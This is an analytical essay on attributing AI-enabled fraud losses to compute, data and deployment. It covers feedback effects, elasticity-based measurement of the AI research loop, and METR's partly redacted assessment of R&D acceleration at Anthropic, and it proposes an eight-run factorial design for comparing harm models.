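Suppose that without growth in deployment, companies couldn't have afforded the extra compute, and data would have multiplied losses by only 1.5. Holding deployment at its old level would then have reduced losses to 30 million dollars instead of 60 million, preventing 210 million rather than 180 million. Better models also attract users, so deployment might have grown less without the extra compute. If deployment had then multiplied losses by 3 instead of 4, holding compute at its old level would have prevented 120 million rather than 80 million.

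Both sets of figures can be correct. The 180 and 80 million are direct effects, calculated with the other drivers kept on the paths they actually took. The 210 and 120 million are total effects, which include the other drivers' responses. Someone studying how fraud works may want direct effects, but a government considering a restriction usually needs total effects. The two total effects already add up to 330 million without data, so nobody should present them as shares.

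A modeller can represent a feedback loop as a chain without loops by giving each variable a date. For example, revenue from deployment in 2025 pays for compute in 2026, which improves the models people use in 2027. The attribution then depends on the year in which the chain begins. A modeller who starts in 2026 takes the new compute as given and attributes its effects to compute, while one who starts in 2025 can attribute them to deployment.

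The order in which compute and deployment change can be misleading about which one drives the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI companies get most of their budgets from outside investors rather than current revenue. Some of this year's compute therefore depends on the future deployment that investors expect. If investors lost confidence, compute could stop growing before the number of users changed.

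### Measuring the research loop

The paper, written by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, also proposes a way to measure these loops. It uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For the loop from AI to AI research, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

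$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI assistance. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort rises with AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much capability rises with better algorithms. If the product is above one, progress keeps speeding up even if companies stop adding researchers and compute. If it is below one, the loop amplifies other improvements but can't sustain acceleration on its own.

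Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a gain of 6.5 points goes with about 2.7 times as much training compute. The condition then holds if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

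They estimate that the actual effect is about 9% per point, by spreading the fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's internal survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they also expect the effect per point to have grown. If productivity rose by 30% over the first eight points and the rest of the gain came over the last eight, the recent effect would be about 14% per point.

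The ratio of 9% to 15% implies a loop strength of about 0.6, which is far from negligible. In this model, a permanent 1% increase in research effort from other sources would eventually improve algorithms by

$$1+0.6+0.6^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.6}=2.5$$

percent, instead of 1%. AI could therefore more than double the long-run return to research without any self-sustaining acceleration. The loop also creates an attribution problem of its own, because 1.5 of the 2.5 points come from AI's response to the original improvement. An analyst could credit them to AI or to the people who did the extra research.

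The conclusion that the loop is below the threshold is fragile. One of the estimates the paper lists has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and there is some evidence that effort is growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

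An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, including improving algorithms, without improving as quickly at everything else. Losses from software exploits might then grow faster than losses from scams that depend on persuasion. The acceleration might also be short if AI helps with only some parts of research. For example, code that already uses its hardware at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

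The calibration leaves out revenue. Including it requires five more elasticities, such as how much AI capability adds to economic output and how much extra data adds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on how capability affects output, and few estimates of what companies spend on data. The loops from deployment to compute and data are therefore even harder to quantify than the research loop.

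### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

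The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable analyses of the data, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

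The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace.

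Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still minor. In informal Slack polls, respondents with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual speed is not the same as the company's overall speed.

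If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI accounts for only 40% of current progress. AI's share of the increase also depends on the attribution method. Suppose the 80% means that without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one. If the effects multiply, AI raised the pace by a factor of $2/1.2\approx1.67$. AI alone would then have provided 67% of the increase, and its Shapley share would be 73%.

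AI's share also overlaps with those of compute and data, because Anthropic's AI assistants run on inference compute and were built with earlier training compute and data. METR's confident statement about compute concerns training. If Anthropic has also greatly increased the compute its researchers use to run AI assistants, as OpenAI has, an analyst could credit some of the 80% to compute instead.

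Outsiders can't settle such questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

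The blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Modellers would need that part most to judge whether a shortage of compute or data could soon weaken the loop. METR said it saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the issue changed several times during the project and that it has little confidence in this conclusion.

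Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings and defended the redactions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

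Anthropic's public statements were less alarming than its internal ones. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the same document Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

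METR's independence has limits too. It takes no payment from AI companies, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Cunningham and Whitfill also work at METR, so their paper and the assessment are not fully independent of each other.

Other factors could explain part of the speedup. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional. It also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore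 speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. OpenAI found only a small increase at its own company, which is another reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

The evidence makes it hard to treat algorithms as a driver that grows independently of AI capability, but it doesn't justify using 80% in a harm model as a measured value. A modeller could instead run the model with AI's help to researchers set to zero, to METR's central estimate, and to the low and high ends of METR's range.

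### Shares or interventions

Researchers could keep publishing shares but always state the method. A share condenses many model runs into one number, and Shapley and LMDI shares add up to the whole increase. If deployment accounted for more than half of the rise in fraud in several independent models that used the same drivers and method, researchers would have a good reason to measure deployment first. SaferAI's finding that no single term dominated the uplift across its nine scenarios is useful in this way, though no policy follows from it directly.

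The opposing view is that modellers should report only the effects of specific interventions. A government can't directly remove 52% of an increase, but it can delay a release, require identity checks or limit what AI agents may do without approval, and it needs to know what each measure would achieve. A reader who sees 115 million dollars beside "deployment" may think that freezing deployment would save that amount, when in the fraud example it would save 180 million, or 210 million with feedback. The effect of an intervention still has a clear meaning when there are thresholds and feedback loops. Jackson and colleagues point out that causal models offer a mathematical framework for predicting such effects, but that current AI risk frameworks can't handle the number of variables or the dynamic interactions between them.

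The effects of interventions overlap, so freezing compute saves 80 million and freezing data saves 120 million, but freezing both saves 160 million rather than 200 million. Modelling groups can also study different interventions, which makes their results as hard to compare as today's projections.

The second view seems right for policy, because a decision depends on what would change if the government acted. Shares are more useful for comparing models and for deciding what to measure. Modellers can get both from the same runs.

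### Eight runs per model

A factorial design runs every combination of the drivers' levels. With three drivers at two levels each, this takes $2^3=8$ runs, one for each row of the fraud table. The organisers of a comparison would give every group two harmonised paths for each driver. One path might continue recent growth to 2030, and the other might hold the driver at its 2026 level. Each group would publish projected harm for all eight combinations.

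Readers could then calculate single-driver effects, interactions and Shapley values themselves, and read off the direct effect of freezing any driver or pair of drivers. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios resemble only the first and last rows. Two models could match on those two rows and still differ on the rest. For instance, freezing compute saves 80 million dollars if losses multiply as in the original example, but 220 million with the threshold.

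The protocol would have to define the drivers carefully, because more data with the same compute could mean training a smaller model on more text, which made the Chinchilla model worse in the earlier calculation. A better protocol would vary the amount of data available and let the simulated developer decide how much to use.

Most harm models have no settings for compute or data, so the organisers could use a separate capability model to convert each of the four combinations of compute and data into a capability score. Each harm model would then run with every score at two levels of deployment. Errors in the capability model would affect all the harm models, so the organisers should repeat the exercise with a second capability model.

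Models that include chance need many runs of each combination. Using the same random draws in all eight combinations would help keep random variation from being mistaken for a driver's effect. Groups could calculate the shares separately for each set of values for the uncertain parameters and publish the range, which would show whether a claim such as "deployment contributes most" holds across those values.

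The eight core runs fix every driver's path, so they give direct effects. Groups whose models include feedback could add four runs in which the drivers respond to one another, one with no driver frozen and three that each freeze a different driver. In the fraud example, these would show the 210 million alongside the 180 million. Two levels per driver are also too few to locate a threshold. Adding a middle level would help but would raise the number of core runs to 27, which is easy for a spreadsheet model but far too many for a panel of experts.

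Experts could manage eight scenarios for one or two important outcomes. To reduce the work, the organiser could give each expert a random subset, as long as the panel together covered all eight. All experts should still answer at least one scenario in common, so that the organiser can check whether one group is simply more pessimistic than another.
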